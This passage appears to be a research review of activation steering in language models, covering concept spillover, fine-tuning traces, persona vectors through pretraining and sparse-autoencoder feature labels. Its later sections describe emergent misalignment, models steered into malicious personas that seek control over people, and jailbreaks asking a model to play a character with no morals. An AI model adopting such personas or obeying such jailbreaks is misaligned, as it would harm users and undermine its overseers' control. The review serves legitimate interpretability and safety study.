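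The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), which studies emotions and story themes. Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rated how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was so far. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

This spillover was partly predictable. The researchers mapped the six emotions using the model's unsteered ratings, and concepts closer together on the map tended to affect each other more. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for themes such as adventure and tragedy. For six concepts chosen to have little in common, the map didn't predict the spillover.

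The paper calls the themes "genres", but they are subjects and moods of stories, not document types. All the stories came from one synthetic collection and had much the same format. So the study shows that raising one concept affects related concepts, but doesn't show that it brings in a format. The spillover could also have come from the vectors themselves, since sad stories often contain anger, and a vector made by contrasting sad stories with others would include some of that anger.

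Steering with a probe's weights at one layer didn't affect the ratings, because later layers undid the change within a few steps. The researchers had to steer at seven layers together. A difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer. It moved unintended concepts less than the probe did, but its largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

### Direct writing

A simpler explanation, which involves no inference about documents, is that the vector might just raise the probability of certain words and layout marks wherever it is added. A vector built from exams would then produce lettered options because it makes the tokens in them more likely.

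Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out a mathematical version of this. In their simplified model, each concept is a set of words, and activations turn into word scores in a single linear step. It follows that a difference of means reweights each possible next token z:

steered probability of z ∝ (unsteered probability of z) × exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z as the next token after the positive examples, minus its average after the negative ones. If an opening bracket is typically ten times as likely after the positive examples as after the negative ones, steering at α = 1 multiplies its weight by ten in every context.

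In this model too, the total probability of the concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as strength increases, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed roughly that shape in language models. The sigmoid that Bigelow and colleagues found therefore doesn't favour inference over direct writing. The breakdown at high strength doesn't either, because in a real model a large enough vector swamps the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. At an extreme setting, the most likely next words for a "medical" vector included "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients".

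Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of direct writing in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematical problems, rather than using a contrast set. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector mainly made answers more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

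But steering usually takes place much earlier in the network, where the simple version fits less well. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for earlier layers changed the final activation in ways that were similar to one another but quite different from the effect of the last-layer vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that when they steered at the final layer, the words that dominated at very high strength generally had the most extreme values of M, but this did not hold when they steered at intermediate layers.

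The persona experiments are also hard to explain as a fixed push towards particular words. The persona answered "Yes" to only half of the questions, so a vector that always boosted "Yes" would have got the other half wrong. The vector's effect must have depended on the question. The effect also depended on the question in *Stories in Space*, where the model always answered with a number. Steering towards sadness raised that number when the question was about anger and lowered it when the question was about happiness.

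In freely written text, the concept's own vocabulary explains only part of the effect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) counts words associated with the target concept in the answers of a steered Qwen3-8B. When the steering strength rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of these words rose from 2.83% to 3.99%, but the average steering score barely changed (1.33 to 1.35). Across concepts, the correlation between extra use of these words and the score was 0.36. However, the count covered only 20 words per concept, so steering might have boosted other words or a general style.

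Repetition of the concept's name also cannot explain why Gangloff's mathematical vectors changed the model's reading of its own steered text. In the smaller model, the name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words.

### When a written word becomes evidence

The two explanations can also work together. A vector may push the model into writing one word, and the model then continues with the kind of text that word usually begins. This is probably how the word "To" alone improves mathematics. An answer that starts with "To find the area" is likely to be a worked solution, and working through the steps helps the model reach the right result.

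*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Changing the choice of experts to favour digits at every token raised the share of digits in the output from 8.5% to 79%. Doing this for only the first four tokens still raised the share to 60%, because the digits already written made further digits likely.

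A push towards the concept of money, by contrast, made money words 3.6 times as likely as a random change of experts did, but the model didn't go on to write about money. The researchers suspect this is because concept words don't reinforce themselves as digits do. If this also holds for ordinary steering vectors, a small push towards a layout could dominate the output even when an equally strong push towards a subject has no lasting effect.

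A steered model conditions on its own output, which complicates any test based on finished text. A vector that only boosts an opening bracket might still produce a complete exam paper, because the model would continue the text to fit the bracket. To tell whether the vector also raises other exam conventions directly, researchers would need to measure the probability of those conventions before the steered model has written anything, or after a fixed text that is the same with and without steering.

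### Telling the explanations apart

One way to test the two explanations is to steer the model on a prompt whose context points to a different genre. Suppose the prompt in the worked example opens with usernames and a quoted reply, which are 50 times as likely in forum text as in the other two kinds. The probability of lettered options before steering is then only 1.2%. Under the inference explanation, raising the concept's log-odds by 3 still makes the concept likely, but as part of a forum discussion, so the probability of lettered options hardly rises. Under the direct-writing explanation, the vector multiplies the odds of lettered options by the same factor in every context. The table uses a factor of 7.7, chosen so that both explanations give 26% without the forum context.

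| | Concept | Lettered options, if inference | Lettered options, if direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context, unsteered | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| No context, steered | 58% | 26% | 26% |
| Forum context, unsteered | 5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Forum context, steered | 52% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The forum context makes the lettered options less likely in both columns, so that drop doesn't distinguish inference from direct writing. The two differ in how much steering multiplies the odds of those options once the forum context is added. The factor falls from 7.7 to 2.2 with inference and stays at 7.7 with direct writing.

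Inference and direct writing should also give different results at high steering strengths. With inference, the share of exams can't rise above 63%, the share of exams among texts that contain the concept, so the probability of lettered options levels off at about 44%. With direct writing, that probability keeps rising unless the vector boosts some other token more. However, real models may break down before they reach the plateau.

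A third test is to check whether steering produces conventions that were absent from the contrast set. Researchers could build a vector for a chemistry concept entirely from forum posts, then see whether steering produces lettered options or instructions to candidates. They would also have to confirm that the model predicts exam text equally often after posts in both halves of the contrast set, because M(z) depends on what the model predicts after each post. If the concept already leads the model to predict an exam, direct writing will boost exam tokens too, even though the posts contain no exam features.

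Image generation may show such associations. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), steering towards "formal" produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, although no prompt mentioned clothing or formality. Steering towards French produced a mansard roof and posters in invented, French-looking words. These examples were selected from concepts for which steering worked. They would count as learned associations only if the vectors' source material didn't contain these details. It is similarly unclear whether the source material explains why the grading vector in *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* also made a model more willing to take violent actions.

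## Steering with vectors whose training text is known

The easiest way to check whether a vector brings back its source text is to choose that text. In a few experiments, researchers trained a model, or the vector itself, on known texts and then looked at what the steered model wrote. Others have traced vectors for character traits back through the training of a model with public data, but have not linked the vectors to particular documents.

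### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, often on texts about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned this way, made from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example that a cake should bake at 450°F and go straight from the oven into the freezer. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The last was trained on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats.

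The researchers ran the same 10,000 web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in the middle layer's activation:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The web texts were the same for both models and had nothing to do with cakes or finance, so only the fine-tuning could have introduced those topics into the vector. In an ordinary contrast set, texts about cakes in one half would introduce the topic directly.

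They then added δ at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on the cake documents began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". A model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks instead of telling a joke.

To score the resemblance, Minder and colleagues used a separate model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. They took the average cosine similarity between the steered answers and 500 samples of the fine-tuning data. For comparison, they did the same for unsteered answers and for ordinary chat data. Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers were. In another test, a GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had learned. With the steered answers, a list of words associated with δ and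 five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. Without δ, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The similarity score mixes subject with form, so a chatty answer about cakes would also score well. The evidence that the layout comes back is in the examples, such as the heading on the cake text. The researchers also steered each model at the highest strength they found that kept at least eight out of ten answers coherent. Because they steered the fine-tuned model, which had already been trained on the documents, the results don't show that δ could produce such text in the original model.

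The cat model's training text consisted entirely of numbers, but steering turned its joke into "a cozy cat coffee". In this example, the vector carried a trait of the model that had generated the text, but not the text's visible format. Minder and colleagues left this model out of the similarity scores because its data looked so different from any normal answer.

### Why the text comes back

Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so the model can improve its predictions by assuming it is always reading about baking. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse. In the Qwen and Llama models, predictions of ordinary web text got better, which suggests that the constant assumption was a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model they got slightly worse,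 but making the same replacement along control directions had about the same effect.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) shows how fine-tuning can work like a steering vector. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by training only a small add-on to one layer. They recorded what the add-on contributed at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For most of their tasks, nearly all 40 contributions lay along the same line, so the add-on was steering the model in one direction even on the unrelated passage.

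In a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, the words closest to this direction included "lowering", "cautious" and the apparently unrelated "clarinet". For models that had learned facts about a disguised city or function, the closest words made no obvious sense. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly on the city and function data. Different random starting points gave vectors that had little in common but still worked. So the training text doesn't determine a single direction, even when it is known exactly, and comparing directions may be less informative than comparing what they make the model write.

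### Mixing in other text

If the trace comes from a dataset with only one subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 reduced the trace considerably, and with 80,000, steered answers were about as close to the fine-tuning data as the baseline was. But the added texts also made the models learn the documents' false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, where 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the trace. Mixing chat data into the bad-advice datasets left more of the trace, and those models still gave misaligned answers.

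More varied training also left much weaker traces. Three models fine-tuned on food images, medical scans or overhead images showed almost none. The researchers found no clear trace when they compared three models before and after chat training. They didn't have the developers' chat data and used a public chat dataset instead, so they could have missed a trace of something specific to the developers' data.

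Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that have had normal post-training. Safety researchers often build such models to test their methods, and a method that succeeds on them might be detecting a signal that is far weaker in other models. The results are also limited as evidence about steering vectors in general. They show that a vector can bring back training text even when it was computed from unrelated texts, but not that a chemistry vector in an ordinary chat model brings back the exam papers from the model's pretraining.

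But the mixing result doesn't rule this out either. The researchers measured δ on unrelated text, so it captures only what the fine-tuned model carries into any text. Training on a mixture should make a model less likely to predict baking-manual text in a news story, but the model may still predict it when the subject is cake. If so, mixing would not remove the link between the subject and the kind of document, and a vector for cake might still push the output toward a baking manual.

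### An assistant made of added vectors

Steering can also bring in a whole format. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an attempt to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, into a chatbot using only steering vectors. The author left the model's parameters unchanged and trained one vector for each of its 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in total, to make the model better at predicting chat transcripts. Some versions used three vectors per layer. The author trained the vectors on between 100 and 20,000 transcripts from Tulu 3, a public collection of conversations for post-training.

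With the vectors added, the base model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and often ended its turn with the end-of-turn token. One of the better versions, trained on only 1,250 conversations, could usually hold a conversation for six to eight exchanges before it began inventing the user's messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on 25 tasks. The best scores approached those of Qwen's own chat model, and the main weakness was ending turns.

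At a steering strength of −1, the model still wrote conversations but rarely ended its turns properly, so the conversational layout can't have depended entirely on the vectors. The prompts were probably enough to suggest it. At about three times the normal strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and beyond four times it stopped immediately. The post doesn't explain why it used Spanish.

This is an informal experiment without a random control. Unlike in ordinary steering, the author trained the vectors specifically to reproduce chat transcripts, so chat-like output was expected. But the vectors contain only 92,000 numbers, too few to hold knowledge of French history or the skill of answering questions. The model must have acquired these in pretraining, and the vectors mostly made it use them in a chat. Pretraining data may well include chats too, since recent web pages contain many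 AI transcripts and some developers add example instructions before post-training, as Olmo 3's developers did. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a vector can select a kind of document the model already knows, but it can't show how the model learned it.

### Persona vectors through pretraining

Olmo 3's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so researchers can see when a direction first appears. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 copies of the seven-billion-parameter version to trace four persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

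A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so each prompt described a character called Alex, who was malicious in half of the prompts and kind in the other half. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". GPT-4.1 mini discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The vector for evil was the mean activation for the remaining malicious continuations minus the mean for the remaining kind ones.

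The method first worked after 0.22% of training, or about 13 billion of 6.1 trillion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write well enough to supply the examples, so the directions may have existed earlier. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by saying that Alex would make things nobody else could make. When steered with the evil vector, the model wrote that Alex decided the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Random directions of the same size and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels had almost no effect on the traits.

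This is good evidence that these traits don't originate in post-training, because post-training hadn't happened yet. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, although later ones worked better. The result was less clear in Apertus, an open model with eight billion parameters. Vectors for evil taken before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

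Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists throughout training. This seems too strong, because the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far more than chance, but it means they share about 9% of their squared length. Some of the difference may come from the contrast set, which changed during training because each copy of the model wrote its own examples.

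### Different kinds of evil

To see which version of a trait the vectors captured, the researchers had a language model sort the evil continuations into four types proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. The second and third types were rare at every stage. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining in both Apertus and Olmo 3. For sycophancy, the share of continuations that avoided addressing a problem directly fell during pretraining in Olmo 3 but not in Apertus.

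These figures are for the contrast set, not the steered text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts explain part of the pattern. One prompt describes Alex as finding "a deep, unsettling satisfaction" in other people's pain, and unsurprisingly, some continuations were sadistic.

They also made evil vectors from two other kinds of text: short dialogues between Alex and friends or colleagues, and short stories written by the model. They tested each vector on all three kinds of prompt. The table gives the increase in the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the finished Olmo 3 base model.

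| Vector made from | Description prompts | Dialogue prompts | Story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector worked on every kind of prompt, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories could be chance. The vectors did not do consistently better on their own kind of text. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the story vector beat the dialogue vector in dialogues, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue vector did best there by a wide margin. In Apertus, the best vector for each kind of prompt was the one made from the same kind of text. In dialogues, for example, the dialogue vector scored 18.6 and the story vector 11.1. This looks like an effect of genre, although individual answers varied so much that no single comparison is reliable.

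The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5. The kind of text itself should mostly cancel out, but any difference in how evil appears in descriptions, stories and dialogues would remain. The way the texts were produced could also explain the low similarities. GPT-5.1 drafted the example dialogues and an uncensored Llama model drafted the example stories, so the examples differed in source and content as well as form. In addition, 72% of the descriptions passed the filter, but only 28% of the stories and 14% of the dialogues did, which left the dialogue vector with few examples.

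The steered text also showed different types of evil depending on the vector. In Olmo 3, harm as a means to an end was the most common type with all three vectors, but the description vector produced more wounded pride, and the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism. The type probably depends on the particular examples and the model, since the dialogue vector should have had similar effects in both models if the dialogue form itself favoured one type. The labels are uncertain, because the human check of the sorting included only two cases of wounded pride.

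None of these tests measured whether a vector made from dialogues causes a model to write dialogue, because the prompts already set the form. The published samples contain hints that steering brings in fiction. After a sentence about how to treat people who are different, a model steered with an evil vector wrote "The narrator is a man", as if it were discussing a novel. Another answer includes the phrase "His only weakness" and reads like a character profile. At an early stage of training, the unsteered model explained that a refrigerator moves cold air around, while the model steered with the humorous vector turned the explanation into a scene with quoted speech. But these are a few selected samples, and base models often drift into stories without steering. Counting how often each genre appears in steered and unsteered continuations would show whether steering changes the genre.

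### Whether models keep track of a text's source

A vector can steer a model toward a source only if the model represents something that distinguishes that source. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports early evidence of such representations in Pythia, a family of models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Each document in the Pile is labeled with the collection it came from. The researchers trained probes that could use only a few neurons, or even just one. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside a layer's perceptron.

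Some neurons were active almost exclusively in one kind of text, such as French, US patents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron was active on it only in Go. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting that kind of text but barely affected its predictions of other kinds. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing a French neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was 0.2%, so a large model seems to depend much less on any single neuron.

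It is harder to tell whether these neurons respond to the source itself or to something that usually goes with it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1. On a wider sample, fewer than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings, so the neuron was responding to a format that occurs throughout a paper.

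*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) finds that the activations of BERT, a small language model from 2018, are similarly sensitive to which model wrote a text. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 of BERT's 9,216 neurons were enough to distinguish AI-written text with an accuracy of 86.5% to 97.2%. The generators included GPT-2 and Llama, which came out after BERT, so BERT can't have learned what their writing looks like. Its neurons must respond to general properties of style that happen to differ between people and these models.

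Wording alone can also reveal a text's source, and a probe may detect nothing more than that. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore compares its authorship probes with classifiers that use only letter sequences, word sequences or statistics such as sentence length. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) instead tests its genre probes against a copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters. If a probe works just as well on the random copy, the genre can be identified from the text without anything the model learned.

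A steering vector that represents only the style of its training text can still cause problems, because that style appears in the output. A vector that represents the source itself could also add conventions that appear nowhere in the contrast set, as the inference account predicts.

### From pretraining documents to steered text

No study found so far traces a concept vector from identified pretraining documents to the text a steered model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come close because they used a model with public training data, but they leave the question of which data forms the vectors to future work. They suggest that evil appears early because it is common online. That is plausible, but they didn't count how often it occurs or in what kinds of document.

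*DataDignity* (2026) presents methods for finding the document that supports a model's answer. One of them compares the direction in which a candidate document moves the activations with the direction associated with the answer. The test set includes decoys that resemble the right document in topic or wording but don't support the answer. Mistaking a decoy for the right document would matter for steering vectors too. But the method traces individual answers, so it would still need adapting to a vector that represents a concept across many texts.

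A more direct test would be a controlled experiment in which researchers train two small models on nearly the same data, with an invented concept appearing only in exam papers for the first model and in many kinds of document for the second. They would then build a vector for the concept in each model, using the same contrast set with no exams in it, and count the lettered options in the steered text. Minder and colleagues have already used much of this design, changing the training text while keeping the extraction text fixed. If the first model produced clearly more exam layout across several training runs, the difference would have to come from the training documents, because the contrast set would be identical.

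## When a feature's label and its steered output differ

The label of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature may name a subject but not the kind of text on which the feature is most active. Steering with the feature can then change a model's voice or style in ways the label doesn't suggest.

### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record how active the feature is at each token, and have a person or a language model describe the passages where it is most active. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists such labels for many open models. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature alone at one typical strength.

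Suppose the passages that activate a feature most are all exam questions about photosynthesis. "Photosynthesis" and "exam questions" both fit as labels, and these passages can't show which one the feature depends on. To find out, the labeller would need to know how active the feature is on forum posts about photosynthesis and on history exams, but the usual method doesn't include such texts.

The choice of collection matters too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite an earlier study of BERT in which the same neuron seemed to mean different things in different datasets. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B using posts that users had tagged by subject on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each post, then chose the tag that best matched the posts with a high share as its label. Features with these labels steered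 much better on AXBENCH than features with Neuronpedia's labels. The chosen features also beat random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features.

This method wouldn't reveal whether a feature also encodes the source of its texts, though. All the texts are forum posts, so a feature for baseball and a feature for forum posts about baseball would get the same tag. AXBENCH's concept grade wouldn't distinguish them either, since it only measures whether baseball appears in the answer.

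### Why one feature may hold two attributes

The way an SAE is trained gives it a reason to combine attributes that usually occur together. Jørgensen and Hansen give the standard training objective, which penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features)

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, and λ is the cost of each active feature.

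Suppose a concept and exam format have perpendicular effects of length 1, and an SAE has room for only two features. It could store the concept and the format separately, or it could store the format as one feature and the concept and format together as the other. The table gives the loss for each kind of text.

| The text contains | Separate features | Format feature and combined feature |
|---|---|---|
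| Concept and exam format | 2λ | λ |
| Exam format only | λ | λ |
| Concept only | λ | λ + 0.5 |

The combined feature needs only one active feature where the separate ones need two. It does worse on texts with the concept alone, because feature activations can't be negative and the SAE therefore can't subtract the unwanted format. If a fraction p of all texts have both attributes and a fraction q have only the concept, combining them gives a lower loss when:

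λp > 0.5q

With λ = 0.1, that happens when the concept appears in exams more than five times as often as elsewhere. Real SAEs have room for far more features and could have separate ones for the concept, the format and the combination. The combined feature would lower the loss whenever both occur, even if the concept is also common in other texts. Someone looking for the concept might pick this feature, and steering with it would also add exam format.

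This confound would arise because the concept and format occur together in the SAE's training text, which usually resembles pretraining data. However, this is only a prediction from the SAE's training objective, and testing it would require training SAEs on texts in which the two occur together more or less often.

### Features that detect machine-written text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They read each feature's top-activating texts themselves, paying attention to style as well as subject. They also steered with the features at strengths from −4 to 4 times the highest activation in a reference dataset, and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed.

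Neuronpedia's label for feature 4645 mentions "keywords on diabetes", but in this collection the feature was most active on long, lively stories full of common phrases. Steering it changed how confidently the model made claims. The model hedged with phrases such as "Some scientists believe that" when the feature was weakened, and wrote that scientists had "proven" things when it was strengthened. The table gives five more examples.

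| Feature | Top-activating texts | GPT-4o's description of raising the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Misplaced numbers, brackets and other scientific-looking tokens | Overly complex sentences |
| 6587 | Numbered lists and step-by-step text | Long introductions |
| 1416 | Scientific documents with missing formulas | Philosophical or metaphorical digressions |
| 6513 | Informal, opinionated speech | Unnecessary background |
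| 14953 | Advice addressed to "you", often legal or medical | Formal, academic wording |

GPT-4o's descriptions sometimes missed what the steered text was like. At the highest strength of feature 6513, the model answered a question about the first person on the Moon by calling Neil Armstrong "a great American hero" and adding "What a cool guy!" This sounds much more like the informal speech in the feature's top-activating texts than the unnecessary background GPT-4o described. Feature 14953 turned every sample answer into legal advice, which also fits its top-activating texts. In these two cases, steering seems to have reproduced the kind of text that activates the feature.

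The documents behind feature 1416 had apparently lost their formulas when someone converted them to plain text. Steering with the feature produced vague, speculative writing instead of text with gaps. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that missing formulas are an extreme form of unclear writing, but this is hard to check.

Some of the effects may also come from steering itself rather than from the particular feature. GPT-4o described features 3608 and 12390 in nearly the same words, as controlling sentence complexity. Yet feature 12390 is most active on linking words in research papers, while 3608 is most active on stray symbols and numbering. The study didn't test random directions, which might also have made the sentences more complex.

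### From a disclaimer to a contemplative voice

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether a label still holds when the steering strength changes. They studied small chat models, which often answer open questions about themselves in a narrow, repetitive vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked eight questions about the model's identity, including "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at every strength. Strength is the length of the added vector, and for comparison, an average activation in the prompts had a length of about 1,577.

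| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers without repeated phrases | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer both when the feature was subtracted and when it was added, whereas a feature that only produced disclaimers should preserve them when added. At +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. But 84 of the 96 answers repeated phrases or used a very small vocabulary. At +1000, all of the answers did, so disclaimers may have disappeared entirely there just because the text broke down.

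The original label may have been part of the problem. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the top-activating answers to two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, both described them as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned AI disclaimers. Introspective reflection is much closer to contemplation than the original label was. But a third copy, which saw only steered answers, also noted that the contemplative framing was "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The steered answers included recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, while the top-activating texts came only from the model's answers to introspective questions. Searching a broader collection might have produced a better label.

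The contemplative voice may come partly from post-training. The words "philosophy" and "reality" each appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers to introspective questions, but in 34% and 31% of the chat model's. The two models received differently formatted prompts, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a philosophical voice may not come directly from philosophy texts in pretraining.

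### A clearer case in Gemma

In Gemma 2 2B, the change of voice was much clearer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled a feature as AI disclaimers combined with comparisons to humans. Without steering, 97.2% of answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% mainly used "we" for the speaker. At a strength of −200, all 36 answers used "we" this way, with phrases such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Their vocabulary was almost as varied as that of unsteered answers, and 88.9% had no repeated phrases.

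The new voice didn't fully replace the disclaimers, which still appeared in 61.1% of the answers. The switch also happened when the feature was subtracted. Top-activating texts show where a feature is high, so a label based on them gives little information about the effect of subtracting it. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that the label is incomplete than that it is wrong.

Two other Qwen features served as comparisons. For a feature about humans creating art, the share of answers containing philosophical words rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500. It then dipped only slightly, to 91.7%, so the voice did not change partway through. For a feature about metaphysical questions, the share rose from 2.8% to 51.4%, then fell to 1.4% at +1000 because 88.9% of the answers had become loops or nonsense, not because the voice had switched.

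Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with introspective answers. They decided in advance to flag any feature whose usual vocabulary disappeared while the text stayed coherent. This rule flagged one feature, but its steered answers were words separated by commas. The rule missed the disclaimer feature because that feature's usual vocabulary became more common at +500. In a second screen, they looked for any large change in vocabulary, but AI checkers judged the text from all ten leading candidates to be broken.

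This null result doesn't show that changes of voice are rare. At the strengths that changed Qwen's voice, its text was usually already repetitive, so there were few coherent answers to find. Gemma and Llama stayed coherent at the strengths that changed their voices, but the researchers didn't run the screen on them.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known feature that changes a model's voice comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after such training. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and identified the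 ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest "toxic persona".

Wang and colleagues looked up the feature's top-activating passages in WebText, an open collection of web pages, because the SAE's training text is not public. One was a transcript of two German servicemen in the Second World War joking about their attacks, including shots fired at mansions. Another was a mock history of Texas that cheerfully described prisoners of war as slaves. A third was a news report on an award for sexist remarks. The researchers summarise the passages as quotes from "morally questionable characters". In chat data, the feature was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

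Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made its answers resemble those of a comically evil character. When offered one wish, the model wrote that it wanted control over everyone's life, and when told to design a religion, it described one that would keep its followers obedient through fear. The feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it get more facts wrong, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could do both.

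### A trait, a character or a kind of text

These findings leave three possibilities for what the toxic persona feature represents: a trait such as cruelty, a character with several such traits, or a kind of text in which such characters often appear.

Wang and colleagues favour the view that the feature represents a character. Their main evidence is a test on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, in which the feature was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character with no morals. When one of these jailbreaks was compared with an ordinary instruction, the feature was more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. When one was compared with a jailbreak that used another method, such as claiming that a harmful request is for historical research, the feature was more active on the character jailbreak 93% of the time. A harmful request alone therefore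 doesn't activate the feature as strongly as a request to play such a character.

But these prompts combine a detailed character with bad behaviour. Separating the two would also require prompts that describe a harmless character in equal detail. If the feature stayed inactive on those, it might represent the bad traits rather than characters in general. The prompts could also share a style, since many are long instructions that say there are no rules.

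There is less evidence that the feature represents a kind of text. The three web passages come from a transcript, a satire and a news report, which have little layout in common. Steering changes the personality in the published answers but largely keeps the usual chatbot format of introductions, numbered points and bold headings.

Some of the other nine features look more like kinds of text, with labels such as "sarcasm in fiction", "conflict in fiction", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". Wang and colleagues compare many of them to the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described, which track a property shared by a long stretch of a document. These features also made GPT-4o more misaligned, so a feature whose label sounds like a harmless genre can affect safety. The researchers graded the answers for harm and absurdity but didn't count how many turned into stories or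 reviews.

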